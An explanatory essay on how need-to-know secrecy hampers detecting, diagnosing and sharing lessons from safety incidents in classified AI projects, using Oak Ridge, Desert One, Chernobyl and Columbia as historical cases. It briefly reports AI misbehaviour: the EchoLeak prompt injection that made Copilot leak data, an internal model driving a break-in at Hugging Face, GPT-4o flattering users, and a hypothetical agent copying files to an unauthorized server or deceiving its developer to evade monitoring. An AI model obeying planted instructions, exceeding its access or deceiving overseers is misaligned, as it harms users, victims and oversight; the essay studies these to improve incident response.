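# Need-to-Know Secrecy and the Response to Safety Incidents in Classified AI Projects

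## What need-to-know secrecy is and what incident response requires

Under the need-to-know rule, a person may see a secret only if their task requires it, whatever clearance they hold. Armies, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have worked under this rule for generations, and AI companies have begun to copy it. It limits how much any one spy or careless employee can give away, but it also makes it harder for any one person to work out what caused an accident, because the relevant facts may be spread among several people who are not allowed to discuss them with each other.

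A commercial case shows the conflict on a small scale. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan 2025) points out that the public advisories omit the details needed to explain why the agent complied. The agent may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or distinguished them and obeyed anyway. These faults need different repairs, and outsiders cannot tell from the public record which one Microsoft fixed.

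### Clearances, compartments and who decides

The American rules for government secrets are set out in a presidential order, ISOO's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, is the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. Its director still cited the order as the source of the rules in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

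The order sets three levels of classification, based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A clearance is an official finding that the government may trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Before seeing particular information, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that information.

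The order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific information to "perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". Investigating why a government system failed would surely qualify. But officials who already have access make that decision, and they have to realize that a given investigator's knowledge bears on the secret, because an expert can hardly ask for a file whose existence is secret. The order also requires agencies to establish a need for access before they start clearing anyone. An expert whom an agency would want only after an accident has no such need beforehand, and so may well lack clearance when the accident happens. There is an exception for emergencies that threaten life, but it has its own limits.

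Some secret information is further restricted to a compartment, which has its own list of people who may see it. Adding a person to that list is called a read-in. The strictest version the order describes is the special access program. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies can create one: the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the Departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy. They need either a statute that requires the program or a finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules will not protect it. They must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can restrict ISOO's access to its director alone, so the only person at ISOO who knows what a program does may be someone whose job is to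 oversee its secrecy rather than the safety of its technology.

People outside the federal government face further limits on access. Inside Defense reported that a 2010 order set up a program for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector people. The order capped their access at Secret unless the sponsoring agency found, case by case, that an applicant had a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for Top Secret or compartmented material. Many of the people who best understand large AI models work in the private sector.

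### How companies do the same thing

A company cannot classify information, so it limits access in other ways. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, managers keep teams separate, and administrators set computer permissions that restrict who can use an unreleased model or copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy in 2022, a rare written example of need-to-know rules. Conjecture classifies each project as secret, private or public. A secret project is limited to a written list of named people, and a private one is open to named groups. The default mantra is "need to know", and ideally nobody without a need learns even how many secret projects exist. To add someone to a secret project, a member goes to the project leader and then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. An "infohazard coordinator", at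 the time the chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to everything and can veto the addition. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job immediately.

Conjecture justified this with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 percent. At 95 percent each it is 21 percent, and at 90 percent each it is 4 percent. The calculation is crude because it treats people as independent of one another and counts any leak as a total loss, but a leak does become more likely as more people know the secrets.

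The policy helps an investigator because the coordinator has a map of all the secret work, so at least one person can tell which project a strange event belongs to. But staff by default share secrets aloud and keep them out of messages and documents where possible, which leaves an investigator to reconstruct unrecorded details from people's memories. Conjecture aimed the policy mainly at accidental leaks and left defense against spies to other rules.

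OpenAI appears to run something similar on a much larger scale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company develops projects under a system of "tenting", which limits information to staff who have been "read into" a project, a term the government also uses. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, which employees could discuss only with colleagues who also had access. These accounts, and a third in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, all draw on one Financial Times article that relied on unnamed people close to the company, so they count as a single source. OpenAI said that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and did not respond to any specific incident. This seems to confirm that it tightened its controls, but not every detail of the reports.

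The practical difference from government is speed. A company can change its own access list the same afternoon to let an outsider help, though it may not want to.

### What counts as an incident, and whose secrets are involved

A safety incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside the limits its operators set. The usual definition, from the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries), is narrower. It requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and classifies the rest as "hazards". The wider meaning is more useful for learning because people can learn as much from near misses as from accidents, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. They also distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system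 from malicious outsiders. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, it is a safety incident for the agent's developer and a security incident for the victim, so the developer and the victim may start by asking quite different questions.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of California's statute on the most powerful AI models, defines incidents more narrowly. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. If a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, the event counts only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

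Secret AI projects come in three kinds, and the facts lie in different hands in each:

- A government can build and run its own AI program. Officials then hold most of the facts, and classification rules govern them.
- An agency can run a commercial model on a classified network. The company knows how it trained the model, the agency knows what the model was doing, and neither may be free to tell the other.
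- A company can keep its strongest models to itself. It holds nearly everything, and what stops it from sharing is commercial interest, fear of theft and its own contracts.

The second kind is likely to grow. In *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a June directive that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and also tells agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. In March, ISOO (2026) issued guidance on using AI tools with classified information. As for the third kind, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model was the main driver of a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

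### Five stages of response

The response to an incident can be divided into detection, notice, containment, diagnosis and sharing the lesson. These stages overlap, and containment often has to begin before notice is given, but each stage requires different facts from different people.

Detecting an incident requires a record of what the system did, which comes from whoever monitors the computers, and knowledge of what its operators allowed it to do, which comes from the project team. A security analyst who is not read in to the project may see odd network traffic but have no way of knowing that an AI agent produced it, or that the agent was not supposed to have network access.

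Notice means telling the people who must act and the people who might get hurt, and it requires few facts. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Developers there have 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. In both states, a company that is slow to detect an incident can therefore lawfully report it late.

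When California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports about internal use, it must also restrict them to its own staff with a "specific need to know". The statute excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the duty to report does not cover much of what might go wrong in a government program.

To contain an incident, responders need to know what the agent can reach, including its passwords and tools, the other agents it exchanges messages with, and anything it has stored for later. The project team knows some of this, and the owners of the connected systems, who may work for another company or in another country, know the rest. Containment also requires someone who has the authority to switch off the systems involved and knows that they exist.

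Diagnosis, finding out what happened and why, requires far more information than the other four. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to a chain of causes in how the developer trained and built the system, in the task and its surroundings, and in how the agent handled the information in front of it. To test these explanations, an investigator wants the activity log, the system's documentation with a history of changes, and information about each tool the agent used. The log should include every input, output and step of written reasoning, although the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action. A serious case may also require re-running the incident on the same version of the model, with the same surrounding software. Nearly all of this belongs to the developer or to whoever deployed the agent, and much of it is what a secret project is meant to protect.

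Even full access to records may not be enough to establish the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company had all its own records, but its best explanation was still a hypothesis that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. If each change had belonged to a separate compartment, perhaps nobody could have examined them together.

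Delay also makes an investigation harder, because logs are kept for a limited time. European law requires them to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognizes a compromise that an attacker built up slowly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. An expert who gets access only after a long argument about clearance may find that the evidence has been deleted.

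The last stage, sharing the lesson, requires less information about the project and more about the cause. Other developers need to know what sort of failure occurred and how to look for it in their own systems. Only the investigators can supply this, and someone with the authority to release it must approve. Under ISOO's text of the order, government officials can classify a compilation of harmless facts if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. A good accident report is such a compilation and could therefore be classified. Companies have no such rule, but Ezell and colleagues judge that companies have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, and usually lack the logs.

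### Secrecy, concealment and poor monitoring

Secrecy is only one possible reason that a person lacked a fact they needed. In a need-to-know failure, somebody had the fact, but an access rule kept it from a person who could have used it. Everyone may have acted in good faith. In concealment, somebody withheld the fact to avoid blame. Sometimes nobody had the fact, because nobody had recorded it or looked for it.

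Executive Order 13526 already bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Conjecture likewise wrote that its policy covers dangerous technical knowledge and not "PR hazards". But outsiders can't tell from a redacted page whether the redaction follows these rules. People with authorized access can challenge a classification, and members of the public can request a review, but the panel that hears the final appeals had more than 1,200 waiting in August 2026. According to ISOO, over half of them were there because agencies had missed their deadlines. This process is too slow to provide an answer during a crisis. California has a simpler safeguard for the safety documents that developers must publish. A company that redacts one must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy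 permit, and keep the full text for five years, which lets others check the redactions later.

Information can also stay within one part of an organization without any rule restricting it. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May 2026, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders of the July 5 response. That fact alone is equally consistent with an access restriction and with a failure to pass the information on.

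The remedies also differ, because reading in more experts cannot recover logs that nobody kept, and better monitoring does not help an analyst who is not allowed to see the alerts. Later sections therefore group cases by who held the missing fact at the time and what stopped it from reaching the person who needed it, though several cases involve both kinds of problem.

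## How hazard warnings were kept from the people at risk

Need-to-know secrecy can do harm before any incident happens. People in one compartment may know about a danger while the people exposed to it work in another, and no investigator is asking questions because nothing has gone wrong yet. The warning reaches the people at risk only if someone thinks to pass it on and has permission to do so. Warnings failed to get through at a uranium plant during the Second World War, in an American hostage rescue in 1980, and in the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl, although secrecy was only part of the problem in the Soviet case.

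### Oak Ridge, 1944 to 1945

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, restricted what its sites could tell each other. Physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb, while a plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the much more common uranium-238. The Army's policy was to keep all the information at Los Alamos in one place. In *Los Alamos From Below*, his memoir of the war years, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people below them had no idea what they were doing. His claim about the lower-level staff may be too strong, at least for the chemists. Bill Wilcox, who arrived in October 1943, worked with uranium but could refer to it only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum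 of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*.

The hazard came to light by accident. Staff at Oak Ridge kept getting wrong results when they measured the uranium-235 in their samples, and instructions from Los Alamos did not help. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see what they were doing, and the Army let him go despite its objections. On his way through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would and saw no reason not to. Segrè then asked whether it might explode, which they had never considered.

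The Army had considered the danger, but without accounting for the effect of water. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman put at about 20 kilograms, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, so a chain reaction in a water solution needs less than a tenth as much material, perhaps a hundredth. Such a reaction would not explode like a bomb, but its radiation could kill anyone nearby. The officers who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know had therefore already made a mistaken safety judgement. The people who could have corrected it worked at Los Alamos, and the Army's policy gave them no reason to see it. The Army first responded to Segrè's question by complaining that the visit had upset the workers.

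J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much uranium could safely be kept together, one for solutions and the other, Feynman's, for dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. The plant was worse than Segrè had reported. He had noticed boxes of material piled up in one room but missed more boxes on the other side of the same wall. The remedy was simply to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes apart.

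Feynman had a harder time getting permission to explain the reasons for the safety rules. A lieutenant passed on the colonel's instruction to tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that nobody could obey such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. Oppenheimer had given him that last threat beforehand, in case the right technical people did not come to the meeting. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed.

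The threat probably persuaded the colonel as much as the physics did. A lone visitor with a safety concern would have had much less leverage than a laboratory that could refuse to vouch for the plant. After the disclosure, Oak Ridge set up its own groups to do the calculations and began to redesign its plants. When Feynman returned some months later, the engineers had a design meant to stay safe if any single valve stuck. Feynman, who could not read the blueprints, pointed at a symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real flaw, which they could check for on the spot because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

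This account comes from stories Feynman told some thirty years later. He liked a good punchline, and the part about Segrè's visit is second-hand. The remark that the plant "would have blown up" is less precise than the explanation that accompanies it. Nobody was hurt, and large amounts of purified uranium had not yet arrived, so it is hard to say how close the danger was. But if the outline is right, this is an unusually clear case of a failure caused by need-to-know rules. Nobody was hiding a mistake, and although the plant's design advanced faster than its safety work in the wartime rush, the people who could do that work did it as soon as someone asked them. The Army had reason to fear spies, since Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs was passing Los Alamos secrets to the Soviet Union. But most of what the colonel released was elementary physics by Los Alamos standards, not the design of the bomb.

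Feynman saw something similar in a computing group at Los Alamos itself. The Army had recruited bright young technicians to run calculating machines and told them nothing about what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for them to hear a lecture on the purpose of the work, they finished nine in three months and invented ways to contain errors while a calculation was still running. The lecture can't account for all of the improvement, because the group also got Feynman as its new supervisor and began to run several problems at once.

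### Desert One, 1980

On the night of April 24, 1980, eight American helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz to help free the hostages at the US Embassy in Tehran. They were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles at low altitude to Desert One, a refueling site in the Iranian desert where C-130 transport planes would bring the rescue troops. The plan required at least six working helicopters to continue from there, but only five arrived in working order. The commander called off the mission with the president's agreement. During the withdrawal, a helicopter collided with a C-130, and eight crew members died.

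The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked six senior officers who had played no part in the mission to review it. Admiral James Holloway led the group, and the unclassified version of its work, the Joint Chiefs' *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), is usually called the Holloway report. It describes planning in strict compartments, in which people generally knew only what their own roles required. The planners had a good reason for this, because the captors would probably have moved or killed the hostages if they had learned of the raid.

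About three hours into the flight, the helicopters flew into a cloud of fine suspended dust, came out of it, and then entered a second, thicker one. The pilots had not expected the dust and said nobody had told them it could happen. But the task force's weather team had found the hazard months earlier. A 1970 intelligence survey, which the task force had by December 1979, described it, and the plan's weather annex included a table of how often such dust occurred, by place and month.

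The Joint Chiefs of Staff report attributes the gap to a secrecy rule that barred the weather officers from direct contact with the aircrews. The planners had put the weather officers in the intelligence section, also to protect secrecy, and an intelligence officer carried weather information to the pilots on visits to the training sites. The pilots could not question the forecasters, who never heard what the pilots were worried about. A table in an annex is easy to overlook, but a pilot who planned to navigate by sight might well have asked about visibility if a forecaster had been in the room.

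The review group thought it unlikely that direct contact would have changed the outcome. The forecast for that night had not predicted the dust along the route, so the weather team knew about the general hazard but not that the helicopters would meet it. Direct contact might still have made the pilots better prepared, led the planners to look for a way to cope with bad visibility, or led someone to turn the whole flight back early and keep the option of trying again another night.

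Secrecy also kept useful information from a pilot during the flight. Helicopter 5 lost several instruments in the dust and turned back to the carrier when about 25 minutes from clear air. The crew of the leading C-130 already knew that the weather at Desert One was good, but because of strict radio silence, nobody told the helicopter's pilot. He later said that this information would probably have been enough to keep him going, which would have given the mission its sixth helicopter. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, the message could have been sent securely with little risk of revealing the mission. Even with a sixth helicopter, the delay alone might have forced the commander to stop, because the helicopters reached Desert One up to 85 minutes late.

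The Holloway report uses "operational security" to cover both radio silence, which protects against an enemy who is listening, and need-to-know, which protects against one's own people talking. Fear of detection also led planners to rule out sending a plane ahead to check the weather, and it helped keep the number of helicopters down to eight. A planner without that worry would probably have asked for at least ten. These decisions hurt the mission, but relaxing the access rules would not have changed them. Separating the weather officers from the pilots and forgoing an independent review of the plan were need-to-know failures in the strict sense.

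Early on, the planners considered forming a small group of experienced people to criticize the plan as it developed, but decided against it to limit the number of people who knew. In effect, they reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings, but without the staff who would normally scrutinize such a plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report found no evidence that anyone issued a final written plan before the mission, so the chiefs apparently had nothing to study on their own. An outside reviewer with access to every part of the plan might have noticed that the weather annex described a hazard for which the pilots had no procedure. The task force also never rehearsed the whole operation together, partly for secrecy.

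Some of this secrecy achieved nothing. Intelligence officers outside the task force did not get a full briefing at the start, and some felt this made them less useful. Those who regularly worked on the mission figured out what it was, so the restriction delayed their help without keeping the secret from them.

Holloway's group concluded that the planners could have adopted most of its suggestions without harming security if they had started with a more precise security plan. It still wanted a very strict need-to-know rule, but one based on "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". Under this rule, planners would ask who could improve the operation if they knew more, as well as how few people could carry it out. The group called this its most difficult judgement. Secrecy had held until after the withdrawal, and nobody could say at what point wider sharing would have broken it.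 The group's view that more sharing would have been safe is therefore an informed but untested opinion from six officers with wide experience of such operations.

The group also recommended a standing panel so that planners would not face the same choice in the next crisis. It suggested five to seven senior officers, active or retired, who would serve terms of up to three years, keep their clearances current and attend a briefing at least once a year. In a crisis, several of them would review the plan for the Joint Chiefs but take no part in writing it. Because the members would already have clearances, planners could no longer object that there was no time to clear reviewers.

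Need-to-know explains only part of the mission's failure. Three helicopters dropped out, each for a different mechanical reason. The first crew abandoned its aircraft after a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade. Technicians had inspected 210 blades from this type of helicopter and found no cracks. The same warning had appeared in training, but no one had researched it and briefed the crews. Holloway's group attributed this to the lack of an established squadron with its own staff, not to secrecy. The other general fault it identified was that the military had built the organization from scratch in a hurry. It found no evidence of culpable neglect, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone deliberately hid the dust hazard.

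### The RBMK reactor, 1975 to 1986

The warnings travelled further in the Soviet case, and it is much less clear that an access rule stopped them. The main source is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, in which an advisory group to the agency revised its first account of the 1986 disaster. It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg that had gone through the design documents.

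Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design with two faults that made each other worse. When cooling water boiled into steam, the chain reaction could speed up, which produced more heat and more steam. The other fault was in the control rods. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water aside before the absorbing section arrived. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core could speed up for a few seconds. If enough fully withdrawn rods went in together, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power.

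The first warning came on November 30, 1975, when an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK power reactor, released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But in May 1976 a commission of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design recommended more work on its behavior when steam built up, and the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission took these recommendations as proof that the ministry's commission understood the design was to blame. It also said that the people responsible for operating RBMK plants never learned the real causes. The IAEA likewise found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, and blamed poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants.

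Part of the lesson reached Chernobyl's operators, but without its explanation. After 1975 the rules set limits on the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorption still in the core. Below 26 rods the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. According to an account in Nuclear Engineering International, apparently by Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, staff there thought the limits were meant to keep power evenly distributed through the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in showing that the operators were poorly informed, but the IAEA agrees on this point. The operators did not know that a low margin made the steam effect much worse, or that they needed some rods partly inserted for a quick shutdown.

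This is the arrangement the colonel at Oak Ridge first proposed, in which people get a rule without the physics behind it, and the result supports Feynman's objection. People who think a limit is there to keep operation smooth will treat it differently from people who know that the emergency brake may fail beyond it. An AI company takes the same risk when it gives another team a list of forbidden settings for a secret model without explaining what the restrictions prevent.

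The second warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the rise in reactivity as rods went in. Secrecy doesn't fully explain what followed, because the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the finding and announced restrictions on pulling rods fully out. According to the IAEA, nobody imposed these restrictions and the matter was apparently forgotten, since many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, engineers also measured the effect at Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, during its commissioning tests in December 1983.

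The plant had received the notice, but the night shift may not have understood it. Shteynberg's commission wrote that the designers and the people who drafted the operating procedures had not told the staff about the real danger because they themselves did not understand what it could lead to. The designers' proposed remedy supports this explanation. It would have limited how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but would still have allowed a margin of three to five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

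On April 26, 1986, during a test of the unit's backup power supply, the operators had the reactor at low power with almost all the control rods withdrawn. A calculation after the accident put the margin at eight rods. The operators probably did not know this, because the control room had no convenient display of the margin and the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it each time. At 01:23:40 someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. The IAEA judged that the rods' entry was probably a decisive factor in the power surge that destroyed the reactor, though it was uncertain of the exact trigger.

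If the operators had known what the button might do, they would have had strong reason to stop much earlier. They also made serious errors, such as changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. But the safety of a sound reactor would not have depended on the operators knowing about this hazard. The design broke the Soviet safety standards of the time, and until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the same ministry that designed the reactor. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced the main technical fixes, which they could largely have made in 1984, including a higher minimum margin and a stop that kept most rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core.

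It is hard to say how much formal secrecy contributed. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post, asserts that the state kept earlier reactor accidents secret even from the industry's own managers and operators. This would fit the Leningrad case, but a blog post is weak evidence, and the IAEA describes poor communication but does not mention a secrecy rule. The false official cause suggests concealment more than need-to-know secrecy, because a rule limiting access could explain why operators were told nothing, but not why they were given false information. The response to the Ignalina finding looks like neglect rather than secrecy.

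The evidence of concealment is stronger for the period after the disaster. By early June 1986, reports to the Soviet government's commission had already identified some of the design faults. In August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the cause was an improbable series of violations by the operators, and did not mention the problem with the rods. Western analysts could not explain such a large surge from the published figures, so they looked for another mechanism, and some proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts first acknowledged it at a conference in 1987. The IAEA's advisers had found the original explanation plausible and repeated it in their first report, which they corrected only in 1992.

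## How investigators fail when the facts are divided

The IAEA's advisers misdiagnosed the Chernobyl accident at first because other people had chosen which facts they would see. Need-to-know rules put investigators in a milder version of that position, even when nobody means to mislead them. The rules hinder diagnosis more than the other stages of a response, because diagnosis usually requires combining several facts and the investigator does not know beforehand which ones.

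### Proving the need for a fact

Investigators have to show that they need a fact before they can see it, but they often cannot tell whether it matters until they have seen it. Segrè, for example, had no reason to ask about green liquid at Oak Ridge until someone wheeled it past him.

Suppose an AI agent copies files to a server it was never meant to use. An investigator asks for the records of a secret training run, and the project leader asks what the run has to do with the files. The run may be irrelevant. But if it rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any available route, the records may fully explain the incident, and the investigator can't tell without reading them. The project leader has read them but may not know enough about the incident to see the connection. Making the case for access may therefore require facts from both people.

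Something very similar happened at NASA in January 2003. About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris Boeing had used to calibrate it. To narrow their estimate, the engineers needed to know exactly where the foam had struck, and the US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit. In a case study of the accident, NASA (2013) describes the military's equipment as highly classified and far more capable than its own. A formal procedure for requesting such pictures had existed for years, but NASA had rarely used it.

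In a chapter that Spaceflight Now reproduced as *Decision-making during the flight*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images. On the seventh day of the flight the military began planning to take the pictures, and NASA called it off within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She did not ask the engineers analyzing the strike. One manager told the engineers' co-chair that NASA would request pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked the engineers what that meant, most shrugged. They had to prove from their analysis that they needed the images, but the analysis was inconclusive because they did not have them. According to a transcript that SpaceRef published, the agreement with the military's imagery agency also required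 NASA to state how serious its problem was, which is what the engineers were trying to find out.

The board also found that nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the clearance needed to know what the national imaging systems could do. Managers nevertheless argued against the pictures, partly because earlier ones had been too coarse. A mission operations official told Rodney Rocha, the engineers' other co-chair, that the shuttle would probably have to pass over Hawaii, which was only one of many suitable sites. According to Spaceflight Now's copy of the chapter, the board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to learn what image quality to expect. People outside a compartment keep relying on whatever they last heard about a capability, because secrecy keeps them from learning that the information is out of date.

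Still, clearances probably didn't stop the pictures from being taken. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager outside that chain of command, held a Top Secret clearance and knew the procedure, and one of his calls started the military's planning. Managers halted it mainly because the requests had bypassed the official channel and nobody in that channel would take responsibility for them. Ham also worried about losing time for science experiments, and notes from the time record her view that nothing could be done about any damage. Furniss reported for FlightGlobal that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had kept it from accepting the imagery agency's offer, though nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

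The board recommended that NASA require imaging in orbit on every flight, according to Route Fifty's *Crash probe panel urges in-flight shuttle imagery* (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Photos of Shuttles Planned* reported that the imagery agency agreed to take satellite pictures of shuttle flights. If engineers receive pictures of every flight, they don't have to prove a need for them. An AI project could similarly decide in advance which records an investigator receives after any incident.

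### A model of divided access

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how fast the chance of a full diagnosis falls as access shrinks. Suppose a project has *c* compartments and the cause of an incident lies in *k* of them, with one essential fact in each. An investigator may enter *m* compartments. If every set of *k* compartments is equally likely to hold the cause, the chance that the investigator can see every piece is

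C(*m*, *k*) / C(*c*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With ten compartments and a cause spread over three, there are 120 possible places for the cause. An investigator with access to five compartments covers 10 of those, or about 8 percent. The same figure comes from multiplying 5/10 by 4/9 by 3/8, the chance that each piece in turn falls inside the permitted set.

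| Compartments open (of 10) | Chance of holding all three facts | Chance of holding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 92% |
| 6 | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 29% | 99% |
| 8 | 47% | 100% |
| 9 | 70% | 100% |

Someone who can see 80 percent of the project will therefore miss part of the cause more often than not. The right-hand column is perhaps more worrying, because it shows that an investigator with half the compartments almost always finds something relevant, but in five cases out of six it is only part of the cause. The investigator may mistake it for the whole cause, since the open compartments need not contain any reference to what is in the closed ones.

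The model assumes that the cause is equally likely to lie anywhere. This is too pessimistic if the investigator can choose compartments sensibly or follow a clue from one to the next. It is too optimistic if managers are most reluctant to open the compartments that do new and poorly understood work, because those may also be the most likely sources of trouble. The model also assumes that each fact is in only one place, though a real project will have some duplication, and that the investigator needs all three facts, though two might be enough to prevent a repeat. Nobody has measured *c* or *k* for a real secret project, so the percentages only illustrate the problem and don't estimate its size.

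The assumption that matters most is that the investigator works alone. Suppose two investigators are each given five compartments, assigned independently and at random. If they may not discuss what they find, the chance that at least one of them holds all three facts is 16 percent. If they share everything, the chance that they hold all three between them is 39 percent. If someone assigns them opposite halves of the project and lets them talk, they are certain to hold all three between them. Permission to talk can therefore help as much as many extra read-ins, provided the investigators use it.

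### What groups do with divided facts

Psychologists have tested whether groups pool facts that are divided among their members. In a hidden-profile experiment, the facts that every member knows favor a poor choice, while the facts held by single members, once combined, favor a better one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight attractive attributes against four each for B and C. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones, so A looked weak to each member even though the group had the complete file.

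Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided facts. Discussion sometimes made things worse, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61 to 75 percent in one version of the test. Stasser and Titus also asked the students to write down what they remembered before and after talking. Discussion mostly refreshed their memory of good points about the winner, which nearly everyone already knew. The seven groups with divided facts that chose A all started with at least two members who liked it.

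The students had even been warned that their colleagues might hold different information. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies from 25 years in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of small groups, cites their finding that groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full facts. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that how much of the unique information a group brought out correlated with the quality of its decision at r = .56, a large effect. The share of discussion spent on such information correlated less strongly, at r = .25. These correlations don't prove that more pooling would produce equally large gains.

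The 18 percent figure should not be applied to professional inquiries, because accident investigators differ from these students in ways that should help them. Investigators have weeks instead of one conversation, they keep notes, and they know facts are missing and can look for them. The students were also judging merit and had no accepted way to prove anyone wrong, whereas investigators can often test an explanation against a log. Finally, the experimenters arranged the evidence so that the facts everyone shared were misleading, which may not be the case in a real accident.

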